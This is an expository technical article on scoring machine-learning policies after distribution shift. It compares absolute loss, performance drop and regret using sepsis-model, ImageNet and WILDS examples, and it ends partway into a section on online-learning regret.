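# Regret and performance drop as measures of learned policies under distribution shift

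## Policies, losses and shifts between distributions

A learned policy is a rule, derived from data by a computer, that turns observations into predictions or actions, such as a spam filter, a price forecast or a robot controller. People often derive the rule from data gathered in one setting and use it in another, where the data have different statistics. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. After a shift, they can score a policy by how badly it does in the new setting (absolute loss), how much worse it does there than it did before (performance drop), or how far it falls short of the best policy for the new setting (regret). These scores can rank two policies differently, and much of the disagreement comes from the kind of shift.

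Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In *Machine Learning Model to Identify Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a model on vital signs and first laboratory results from Chi-Mei Medical Center, a teaching hospital in southern Taiwan, and tested it on 1,744 patients at Taoyuan General Hospital, a regional hospital in the north. At Chi-Mei, the model flagged 80% of the patients with sepsis and correctly cleared 78% of the others. At Taoyuan, those figures fell to 67% and 70%. Sepsis was also more common at Taoyuan (29% of patients against 21%). Together, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 78% at Chi-Mei and 69% at Taoyuan.

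Nobody trained a model on Taoyuan's patients, so the drop in performance has at least two possible explanations. The model may have been wrong for Taoyuan, and another might have done better there, or Taoyuan's patients may be harder to tell apart using these measurements, in which case any model would have done about as badly.

The same doubt applies to sepsis models in much wider use. Studies of them usually report the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 at outside hospitals for the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software. The company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model's successor. In *Multicenter Prospective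 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the successor's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems, even though each had first fine-tuned the model on its own patients. They attribute part of that spread to sepsis that begins during a hospital stay, which is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with.

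Telling the two readings apart requires a second model, trained on the new population. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* uses this design to study a shift over time rather than distance. For every 100 intensive-care admissions in 2017–2019, a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data missed one more of the 11 septic patients and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it would have in its own period. The paper also tests a model trained on 2017–2019 patients, which gives an idea of the performance achievable in that period.

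### The case in symbols

Let $z=(x,y)$ stand for one patient, with $x$ the measurements and $y$ the outcome, sepsis or not. A *policy* $f$ maps $x$ to a decision, here whether to flag the patient. The *policy class* $F$ is the set of policies the learner may choose from. Lin and colleagues' class consisted of the ensembles of decision trees that their software could build on these measurements.

The *loss* $\ell(z,f)$ measures how bad it is to use $f$ on case $z$. Here it is 4 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct decision. The 4-to-1 ratio comes from F2, the score Lin and colleagues used to set the model's alarm threshold. If every error had a loss of 1, a policy that flags nobody would do better than the model at Taoyuan, with errors on 29% of patients against the model's 31%, even though such a policy is useless to a clinic.

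The *risk* of $f$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss, in the notation of Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(z,f)].$$

Write $P_0$ for the *training distribution* (Chi-Mei) and $P$ for the *target distribution* (Taoyuan). Estimated from the two groups of test patients, the risks are

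$$R_{P_0}(f)\approx 0.21\cdot 0.20\cdot 4+0.79\cdot 0.22\approx 0.34,$$

$$R_P(f)\approx 0.29\cdot 0.33\cdot 4+0.71\cdot 0.30\approx 0.60.$$

Flagging everyone at Taoyuan would give a loss of 0.71 per patient and flagging no one would give 1.16, so under this loss using the model is at least better than either.

The *best achievable risk* is the lowest risk under $P$ of any policy in the class, $R^*_P=\inf_{f\in F}R_P(f)$. For Taoyuan its value is unknown, but it cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed 0.60 because the model itself belongs to $F$. It also depends on the policy class and the inputs, so a richer class or one more blood test in $x$ might lower it.

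Often there are several target distributions, or the target can't be named in advance. The *family of distributions*, $\mathcal{P}$, is the set of targets that a guarantee must cover. It could be just the two hospitals, over which the model's highest risk is 0.60, or every hospital in Taiwan. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, treats each hospital, camera or region as a domain $d$ with its own distribution $P_d$, and builds training and target distributions as mixtures $\sum_d q_d P_d$ with different weights.

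Absolute loss is $R_P(f)$, here 0.60. Performance drop is $R_P(f)-R_{P_0}(f)$, here about 0.25 before rounding. Regret, also called excess risk in learning theory, is $R_P(f)-R^*_P$ when the comparator is the best policy in $F$. For Taoyuan, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60.

### Shifts in inputs, in the relation and in noise

A joint distribution factors as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. In an *input shift*, which most of the literature calls covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Any other shift changes $P(y\mid x)$. It is a *relation shift* (usually called concept shift in the literature) if the best decision for a given $x$ also changes, and a *noise shift* if the best decision stays the same but outcomes become more or less predictable.

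An invented hospital with two patient profiles makes the difference concrete. If a patient has sepsis with probability $p$, flagging costs $1-p$ on average and not flagging costs $4p$, so the best policy flags whenever $p>0.2$. Suppose 90% of patients with profile A have sepsis, at every hospital. The best policy flags them, at a cost of 0.1 each. Profile B varies:

| Hospital | Share of patients with profile B | Sepsis among them | Best decision for B | Best achievable risk |
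|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 10% | do not flag | 0.16 |
| After an input shift | 90% | 10% | do not flag | 0.37 |
| After a relation shift | 20% | 60% | flag | 0.16 |
| After a noise shift | 20% | 15% | do not flag | 0.20 |

The input shift doesn't change the right decision for any patient, but it more than doubles the best achievable risk because more patients are now ambiguous cases. A different input shift could as easily have lowered that risk. Shifts like this are routine in medicine. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) applies a model from one US hospital to others in the same intensive-care database, including one with younger patients and more African American patients and another with older patients. Selection criteria also differ between centers, as *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points out,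 and so does the pool of patients they select from.

Whether an input shift can change the best *policy* depends on $F$. In the table, $F$ contains a policy that treats both profiles correctly, and that policy is best whatever the mix. If $F$ instead holds only "flag everyone" and "flag no one", flagging everyone is far better at the training hospital (0.26 against 2.96), but flagging no one is better after the input shift (0.72 against 0.82). Statisticians call a class *well-specified* if it contains the true relation of inputs to outcomes, and *misspecified* otherwise. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states that in regression, the best predictor stays the same under an input shift if the class is well-specified, but may change if it is misspecified.

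A relation shift can change the best policy even in the richest class. In the table, it reverses the decision for profile B but leaves the best achievable risk unchanged. With 40% sepsis instead of 60%, it would still reverse the decision but would also raise the risk to 0.20. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, list changes in measurement error, user behavior and unrecorded factors as causes. In medicine, standards of care can differ between centers, as can unrecorded traits such as genetic alterations in a tumor. Relation shifts do not seem to be rare. Across five tabular datasets and 86,000 model configurations, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that changes in $P(y\mid x)$ were the most common kind of shift, although benchmarks implicitly concentrate on input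 shifts.

The definition does not work for inputs that occur only at the new hospital. The training distribution does not determine $P_0(y\mid x)$ for them, so there is nothing to compare the new relation with. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that when such inputs exist, the usual measure of a relation shift, an average of the difference over inputs, can take arbitrary values. They instead pair each training input with nearby target inputs and compare outcomes within the pairs. Cai and colleagues compare only over inputs that are common in both distributions, because they need this to split a performance drop into parts.

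Noise shifts also change $P(y\mid x)$, so many taxonomies do not list them separately. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) studies a close relative under the name posterior drift: outcome probabilities differ between source and target, while the "true label" for a given input, the likelier one, is the same in both. In the table, sepsis among profile B goes from 10% to 15%. That is not enough to make flagging worthwhile, yet the best achievable risk rises from 0.16 to 0.20 and no policy can avoid it. For squared loss the separation is exact. With $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$,

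$$\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x)-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2]+\mathbb{E}\,[(y-f^*(x))^2],$$

and the last term does not contain $f$. More noise around the same $f^*$, with the same inputs, adds the same amount to every policy's risk and cannot change which policy is best. Losses that count errors are less tidy: in a misspecified class, noise changes the relative cost of mistakes on different patients and can tip the choice between two imperfect policies.

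Real shifts combine these changes. Taoyuan had more sepsis than Chi-Mei, and its septic patients died more often (17% against 13.5%). Lin and colleagues could not compare the two hospitals on age, other illnesses or site of infection, because they had no record of these for the Chi-Mei patients.

### Empirical risk minimization

Most learned policies come from some version of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which picks the policy with the lowest average loss on a training sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from $P_0$:

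$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,f).$$

Lin and colleagues did roughly this with 6,637 patients, using a smooth loss instead of the count of errors and adding a penalty on complicated trees. For each fixed $f$, the sample average approaches $R_{P_0}(f)$ as $n$ grows. If $F$ is not too rich, this happens for all policies at once, so the policy with the lowest average has a risk close to $R^*_{P_0}$. ERM therefore has small regret when the target is the training distribution. When the target is some other $P$, this argument fails because the sample average estimates $R_{P_0}(f)$, not $R_P(f)$.

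Relation shifts are a problem for any method that learns only from the training data, not just ERM. In the invented hospital example, the target could be a hospital where 10% of profile B patients have sepsis or one where 60% do. The training data are the same for both, so such a method must treat profile B the same way at both. If it leaves these patients unflagged, its average loss on them at the second hospital is 2.4, while flagging them would give 0.4. If it flags them, its average loss on them at the first is 0.9, while leaving them unflagged would give 0.4. A useful guarantee needs some data from the target, or a family $\mathcal{P}$ that rules out one of the two hospitals.

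ERM can also fail under input shift, even though the truth about each patient stays fixed. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, construct a class of two predictors in which it does. To illustrate their construction, suppose the good predictor is off by 0.1 on every input, so its squared error is 0.01 under any distribution. The bad one is exact on 96% of training inputs and off by 0.5 on the other 4%, so its average squared error in training is $0.04\cdot 0.25$, also 0.01. If the bad predictor's errors are made slightly smaller, ERM selects it, even with unlimited data. If the target consists entirely of that 4%, the bad predictor's squared error rises to about 0.25, while the good one's stays at 0.01. This 25-fold increase equals the *density ratio*, the largest factor by which any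 input is more common in the target than in training. The example is a worst case, and the failure comes from ERM rather than from the problem itself, since Amortila and colleagues give another algorithm that avoids this multiplication of error without any data from the target.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an important exception for maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as its loss. If only the inputs shift and the parametric class contains the true model, then under technical conditions no method improves on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Maximum likelihood also needs no information from the target. Ge and colleagues add that modern models are expressive enough to come close to being well-specified. That is plausible, but the example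 above shows that a small misfit is harmless only while the density ratio is modest. The result also does not cover relation shifts, which Liu and colleagues found to be more common in tabular data.

ERM can still do better in practice than methods designed for distribution shift. When Koh and colleagues used it to detect tumors in tissue slides, accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% on a new one. Three methods designed to make models robust to differences between domains reached between 59.5% and 68.4% on the new hospital. On a dataset of online comments, however, a method that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group raised accuracy on that group from 56.0% with ERM to 70.0%.

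## Performance drop and what it mixes together

The performance drop, $R_P(f)-R_{P_0}(f)$, has two parts. Adding and subtracting the best achievable risk under each distribution separates them:

$$R_P(f)-R_{P_0}(f)=\underbrace{\big[(R_P(f)-R^*_P)-(R_{P_0}(f)-R^*_{P_0})\big]}_{\text{change in regret}}+\underbrace{\big[R^*_P-R^*_{P_0}\big]}_{\text{change in difficulty}}.$$

The change in regret is how much further the policy falls short of the best policy on the target than in training. The change in difficulty doesn't contain $f$, so it is the same for every policy in the class. Either bracket can be negative. If ERM had plenty of training data, regret under $P_0$ is close to zero, so the drop is roughly the target regret plus the change in difficulty.

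If the best achievable accuracy is 90% on the training distribution and 70% on the target, a policy that is optimal on both distributions drops 20 points and has zero regret. If the two distributions are swapped, a policy that scores 70% on both shows no drop but has 20 points of regret on the target, where the best achievable accuracy is now 90%.

The invented hospital from the previous section has both effects. There, ERM flags patients with profile A and leaves profile B unflagged. If the hospital keeps that policy after each shift, its expected loss per patient changes as follows:

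| Shift | Drop | Change in regret | Change in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift (90% of patients have profile B) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Relation shift (60% sepsis in profile B) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Milder relation shift (40% sepsis in profile B) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Noise shift (15% sepsis in profile B) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The drops of 0.21 and 0.24 are similar in size, but retraining on the new patients would remove most of the 0.24 drop and none of the 0.21 drop.

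### The choice of baseline

Benchmarks usually report a gap between "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" performance. The out-of-distribution figure comes from testing $f$ on the target. For the in-distribution figure, researchers often test the same $f$ on held-out cases from the training distribution, and the gap is then the performance drop. Alternatively, they can train another model $g$ on target data and test it on the target too. The gap is then

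$$R_P(f)-R_P(g)=(R_P(f)-R^*_P)-(R_P(g)-R^*_P).$$

The gap between $f$ and $g$ equals the regret of $f$ minus the regret of $g$, because both models are evaluated on the same distribution and its difficulty cancels. With enough target data, $g$ has almost no regret, so the gap estimates the regret of $f$. With too little target data, $g$ has substantial regret of its own, so the estimate is too low and can even be negative, although true regret is never negative.

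Koh and colleagues argue for testing both models on the target. One of the WILDS datasets asks a model to find wheat heads in photographs, with European fields for training and North American fields for testing. Wheat heads are harder to detect where the crop grows densely, so a model could score lower on one continent even if it had trained there. But a fair comparison needs about as much labeled data from the target as from the training distribution, and none of the ten datasets had that much. As a substitute, Koh and colleagues trained $g$ on a mixture of both, which probably makes the gap somewhat too small because $g$ has to fit both distributions. They reported this kind of gap for four datasets and used other baselines for the rest:

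| In-distribution baseline | Gap on each dataset's own metric | What the gap estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, trained on a mixture, tested on the target | Cell images 9.9, wheat 13.7, satellite images 16.3, poverty maps 0.15 (a correlation) | Regret, probably too low |
| Same model, tested on held-out training-distribution data | Wildlife cameras 16.0, tumor slides 22.9, code completion 7.5 | Performance drop |
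| Same model, average score instead of worst-group or low-percentile score | Online comments 36.2, product reviews 18.1 | Drop from the average to the worst-served |
| Another model, trained and tested on a random split of all data | Molecules 7.2 | Regret and difficulty mixed |

For wildlife cameras and code completion, the drop is a reasonable stand-in for regret. Those datasets have hundreds or thousands of cameras and code repositories, split at random between training and testing, so the training and test sets should be about equally hard. The tumor slides come from only five hospitals, which is too few to rely on chance to even out the difficulty. For online comments, the baseline is an average over everyone, and the worst-off group will nearly always score below that. Still, at least 14 of the 36 points were avoidable, since the worst-group method from the previous section gained that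 much. Regret is always at least as large as the gain from any policy that does better on the target.

The satellite images allow a rough version of the full decomposition. The task is to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 on. The score is accuracy in the worst region of the world. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) lists the original model at 58.3% on held-out images from the training years and 32.3% on the later ones, a drop of 26 points. The model trained on a mixture of years reached 48.6% on the later images. So about 16 points of the drop are regret and 10 are difficulty, although the worst region may differ between the three figures. Irie and colleagues then changed the batch size, learning rate and checkpoint selection. Accuracy rose to 60.9% on the held-out images and 34.8% on the later ones, which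 leaves the drop at 26 points. But the regret estimate would shrink to about 14 points if the tuned model were compared with the old 48.6%, which is why a comparator needs as much tuning as the model under test.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, measured both gaps on seven language tasks where every domain had enough labeled data to train on. Their "source drop" is the performance drop, and their "target drop" compares the model with one of the same kind trained on the target domain. In their example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others. It would have scored 80 on one and 70 on the other if it had been trained on them. The source drop is 15 for both domains, but the target drops are 5 and −5.

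Across more than 14,000 shifts, a large source drop often reflected a harder domain. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variance in source drop on every task except the two sentiment tasks, out of seven in total. On one of these two, which asks for opinions about particular aspects of a product, GPT-4 had a worst source drop of 28.9 points but a worst target drop of only 6.9. The target drop compares GPT-4 only with itself when its prompt contains four examples from the target domain, so a small drop doesn't show that GPT-4 does well on the task. The best fine-tuned models averaged 74.4 on this task when they trained on the domain they were tested on, which is 26.5 points higher than the 47.9 for GPT-4 with examples from another domain.

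Calderon and colleagues also point out that if every domain serves equally often as source and as target, differences in difficulty cancel on average, so the mean source drop equals the mean target drop. These differences need not cancel in a benchmark with one fixed test set, and a benchmark of deliberately hard examples will make models look more fragile than they are.

Recent benchmarks still differ in their baselines. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, test models that predict where road users will move, and report the percentage change in error between familiar and unusual traffic scenes. In one test, the error in the predicted end point rose by 21% for the Wayformer model (from 2.4 to 2.9 meters) and by 12% for a naive predictor that ignores the map and all other road users (from 11.4 to 12.8 meters). The naive predictor degrades less in percentage terms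 but more in meters, and its error is far larger in both kinds of scene. Navarro and colleagues note that a weak predictor may degrade little because its error was already high. They therefore add a score that compares each model with the naive predictor on the same scenes. This score partly corrects for the difficulty of the scenes, but it measures the distance from a poor policy, not from the best one. Their other score compares a model with its own results on randomly split scenes, so harder scenes still lower it.

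*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses the opposite design for image classifiers. It varies the training data, by unbalancing the classes or adding noise, and tests every model on the same test set. Differences in performance between the models are then differences in regret, because the difficulty of the test set doesn't change. This design suits experiments where researchers control the training data, but it can't measure how hard a new hospital's patients are.

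### The re-collected ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, long the main test for image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt its test set as faithfully as possible, using 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, which crowd workers checked under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop. The results also showed little sign of overfitting to the old test set, on which researchers had tuned their models for years. The newer models had the most opportunity for such tuning but tended to lose slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the order of the models barely changed.

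Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, based on each photograph's *selection frequency*, the share of crowd workers who agree that it shows the category in question. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points, respectively. The choice of images therefore changed the drop by about 14 points, even though all the labels were correct. Yet the original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the new set at 0.73 should not have been harder.

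Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this puzzle to noise. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its measured frequency could be too high or too low. The new pool contained many unclear photographs, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new photograph than for an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh judgments per photograph, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one.

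Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted the new photographs to match the old ones on selection frequency. Of the original 11.7-point drop, 3.6 points remained (give or take 1.5), so they attribute 8.1 points to selection. The split depends on the correction for the noise that remains even with 40 judgments. The remaining drop was 5.7 points with no correction and 4.6 with a simpler one. They suspect that differences between workers, which they did not model, could explain some of the remaining drop.

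Whether the 8.1-point drop counts as a change in difficulty depends on the policy class. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people train for the task and then label 1,000 photographs from each test set, accepting any correct label. No person's accuracy changed by more than one point, while every model lost 5 to 8. FixRes, the strongest network compared with them, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, while the best human score fell from 97.3% to 96.7%. If those human scores stand in for the best achievable accuracy, FixRes's regret rose from 1.8 to 7.1 points, and difficulty explains only 0.6 of its 5.9-point drop. If the class contained only the three networks compared with the labelers, FixRes would be the best policy on both sets, and its entire drop would count as difficulty. The five labelers were among the paper's authors, and their scores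 have margins of error of one to two points, so the decimals mean little, but the difference between the human and network drops is too large for those margins to explain.

### Attributing a drop to its causes

Other methods split the drop by what changed between the two distributions. Cai and colleagues separate changes in inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Let $r_0(x)$ and $r(x)$ be the policy's expected loss at input $x$ under the training and target distributions, and let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are common in both. Then

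$$R_P(f)-R_{P_0}(f)=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_0]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r_0]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[r-r_0]+\big(\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_S[r]\big).$$

The middle term compares losses on the same inputs, so it captures changes in $P(y\mid x)$. The left term is large if inputs that were already hard in training have become more common, and the right term is large if the policy does badly on inputs it rarely or never saw. Cai and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts whether people have a job, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. If the left term dominates, they suggest reweighting the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland's population. If the middle term is large, it may help to collect new data from Maryland or add input variables. If the right term is large, it may help to survey the groups that were rare in West Virginia. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML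 performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that economists have long split gaps between groups in a similar way, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop more finely, among the causal mechanisms that generate the data. They compute how the policy's loss would change if only some mechanisms shifted to their form in the target distribution. A mechanism's effect depends on which others have already shifted, so they average it over every order in which the mechanisms could shift. This average is the mechanism's *Shapley value*. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same idea to separate, for example, the effect of a new scanner from that of a new annotation protocol.

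Attributing a performance drop to its causes requires knowing the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the predictor $f(x)=\phi x$ in two possible worlds, one in which $x$ causes $y$ and one in which $y$ causes $x$. If the mean of the cause moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, squared error changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$ in both worlds. The drop is identical, but it is due to a shift in $x$ in the first world and a shift in $y$ in the second. A drop may also come from a fault in the software that computes the inputs, which calls for repairing the software rather than replacing the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing attribution methods do not explicitly separate such faults from real changes in the population.

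None of these attributions contains $R^*_P$, so they cannot replace the split into regret and difficulty. In the invented hospital, Cai and colleagues' middle term is 0.40 after the relation shift and 0.04 after the noise shift. A better policy could avoid all of the 0.40 but none of the 0.04.

### Uses of the drop

The drop's main advantage is that it needs no comparator. It can be calculated from one policy and labeled cases from two places, without training a second model or deciding which policies count as alternatives.

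Performance drop also indicates how far users can trust results from elsewhere. A doctor at Taoyuan who had read the Chi-Mei results would expect the sepsis model to miss one septic patient in five, but it missed one in three. The doctor needs to know about this difference whatever its cause. However, the drop does not show whether retraining would help, and it can make the worse of two models look better.

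Without labeled target cases, users have to predict the drop, which is difficult. Learning theory gives upper bounds, but these can be loose. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests ten methods for predicting performance under shift, on 29 datasets and with 1,444 ready-made models. Most did well when the shift was an artificial corruption of the inputs, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

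## Regret against the best policy for each distribution

Regret, $\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)=R_P(f)-R^*_P$, measures how much worse $f$ does on the target distribution $P$ than the best policy in the class, which the performance drop does not measure. It is zero only if no policy in the class beats $f$ on $P$. Researchers in stochastic optimization call it the *optimality gap*.

The longer name, *best-response regret*, comes from game theory, where a best response is a player's best move given what the other players have done. Here the learner first commits to $f$, then the distribution $P$ is set, and the comparator is the best response to that $P$. The same $f$ is therefore compared with a policy that can differ for each distribution.

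An example from Agarwal and Zhang is small enough to calculate by hand. The task is to guess a number $z$, and the loss is the squared error. Under $P_1$, $z$ is always 0.1. Under $P_2$, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The class $F$ contains only two guesses, 0.3 and 0.6. The guess 0.3 is the best response to $P_1$ and 0.6 is the best response to $P_2$, but other comparators give other numbers:

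| Comparator | Comparator's risk ($P_1$, $P_2$) | Regret of guessing 0.3 ($P_1$, $P_2$) | Regret of guessing 0.6 ($P_1$, $P_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (absolute loss) | – | 0.04, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.26 |
| Best guess in $F$ | 0.04, 0.26 | 0, 0.03 | 0.21, 0 |
| Best of all possible guesses | 0, 0.25 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.25, 0.01 |
| Fixed baseline (always guess 0) | 0.01, 0.50 | 0.03, −0.21 | 0.24, −0.24 |
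| Best guess in $F$ for each outcome | 0.04, 0.125 | 0, 0.165 | 0.21, 0.135 |

Subtracting a comparator lowers both guesses' losses by the same amount on any one distribution, so the gap between them stays the same. In every row, 0.3 is better by 0.21 under $P_1$ and worse by 0.03 under $P_2$. The choice of comparator matters for comparisons *across* distributions. The guess 0.3 does worse under $P_2$ than under $P_1$ when judged by absolute loss or against the best guess in $F$. It does equally well under both when judged against the best of all guesses, and worse under $P_1$ when judged against the fixed baseline.

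### Choosing the comparator

Regret against the best possible policy is the regret within $F$ plus the *approximation error*, the amount by which the best policy in $F$ falls short of the best possible policy. For the guess 0.3 under $P_2$, the total regret of 0.04 consists of 0.03 within the class and 0.01 of approximation error, which arises because the class doesn't contain 0.5. The approximation error can be much larger. After the input shift at the invented hospital, flagging no one has zero regret if the only alternative is to flag everyone, but a regret of 0.35 if the class also contains policies that treat the two patient profiles differently.

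Regret within the class is useful to someone who can retrain the same kind of model on new data, because it is the most they could gain by retraining. Regret against the best policy of any class also includes what a richer model could gain. Neither measure includes the benefit of an additional input, such as another blood test, because both comparators use the same inputs as $f$. The choice of class can also change which policy has the lowest worst-case regret over several distributions.

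With a fixed baseline there is no need to find a best policy at all. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, use one for regression on data whose linear relation varies between groups or periods. They look for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$\max_b\,\big[R_b(\beta)-R_b(0)\big],$$

where $b$ runs over the true coefficients of the groups and 0 stands for always predicting the average outcome. Their practical reason is that a forecaster would like to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction. They tested the idea on the euro–dollar exchange rate, which they forecast one minute ahead from 60 recent price changes. An ordinary least-squares fit had more than half a million training observations. It did very well early in the training period, then tailed off, and did much worse on the test data. The fit with the zero baseline was steadier,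 and its test performance was in line with its training performance.

Replacing the zero baseline with a stronger one does not always help. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that if the baseline is a weighted average of the groups' coefficients, as the pooled fit can be, then any other $\beta$ does worse than the baseline in at least one group. The $\beta$ with the best worst-case performance relative to the baseline is then the baseline itself.

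Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, object that a fixed baseline pulls the chosen policy toward that baseline, and they compare with each group's own best policy instead. They consider two groups, one in which $y=x$ and another in which $y=-x$. The chosen slope is 0 whether the comparator is a zero baseline or each group's best policy. If $3x$ is added to every outcome, the groups' slopes become 4 and 2. Comparing with each group's best policy then gives a slope of 3, midway between the groups, while the zero baseline gives 2, the group slope closer to zero. If any group has a slope of 0, the zero baseline gives a slope of 0 regardless of the other groups.

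Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard such a zero as a useful warning that no single regression is reliable across all the groups. That seems right for a currency trader, who can stay out of the market when the forecasts might be worse than having none. It is less convincing for a hospital that has to make a decision about every patient and already knows that the measurements matter.

### Ex-ante and ex-post regret

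The last row of the table uses a different comparator for every outcome, not just for every distribution. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, distinguish *ex-ante* regret from *ex-post* regret. They take the highest value of each over a family of distributions. For a single $P$, the formulas are

$$\text{ex-ante:}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z,f)]-\inf_{g\in F}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z,g)],$$

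$$\text{ex-post:}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ell(z,f)-\inf_{g\in F}\ell(z,g)\Big].$$

Ex-ante regret is the best-response regret defined above. Its comparator is the best choice for someone who knows the distribution, while the ex-post comparator is the best choice for someone who already knows the outcome. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$\text{ex-post}-\text{ex-ante}=\inf_{g\in F}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z,g)]-\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\inf_{g\in F}\ell(z,g)\Big]\ \ge 0.$$

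The difference does not depend on $f$. Decision analysts call it the expected value of perfect information. It is also the ex-post regret of the optimal policy for $P$, whose ex-ante regret is zero. It is zero only if the same policy is best for almost every outcome, which is usually not the case when outcomes are random. In the guessing example, it is 0 under $P_1$, where $z$ never varies, and 0.135 under $P_2$.

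Fiechtner and Blanchet use the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers at 0.1 each before knowing the demand and sells them for 2. Demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Running out is far more expensive than having papers left over, so the best order is the 95th percentile of demand, about 116 papers. A seller who could foresee demand would earn 190 on average. The best order without foresight earns about 187.9 on average, so its ex-post regret is about 2.1 even though its ex-ante regret is zero.

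Suppose mean demand rises to 110 and the seller keeps the old order. Ex-post regret is then 3.8, of which 2.1 is the value of foresight and 1.7 is ex-ante regret. The seller could have avoided the ex-ante regret by knowing the new distribution. Average profit rises to about 205, so the performance drop, measured in losses, is −17, even though the old order is no longer the best one.

For classification, ex-post regret is often the same as absolute loss. A correct decision about a sepsis patient, for example, has a loss of 0, so with hindsight some policy always achieves zero loss. The two measures differ when even a perfectly informed decision has a cost or profit, as in the newsvendor problem.

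The distinction between the ex-post and ex-ante comparators matters more when decisions are made in sequence. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) gives the example of a trader who sells a large holding in several steps while the price moves at random. Most work on this kind of regret in control theory uses the ex-post comparator, here a trader who foresees every price move. The ex-ante comparator is a trader who knows the probabilities but sees each move only when it happens.

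In their model, every price move comes from the same unknown distribution, so past moves help predict the average of later ones. Among the policies they consider, one that minimizes worst-case ex-ante regret is the standard controller plus a correction based on the average of past moves. In their experiments, the correction coefficients approached those of a controller designed for the true distribution as the number of steps grew. Experience can thus reduce ex-ante regret per step, but it cannot remove the advantage of foresight, because past moves don't help predict the random part of future ones.

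### Regret over many rounds

Online learning, the study of learners that decide repeatedly and adjust as they go, has its own use of the word. There, the *cumulative regret* of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ is usually

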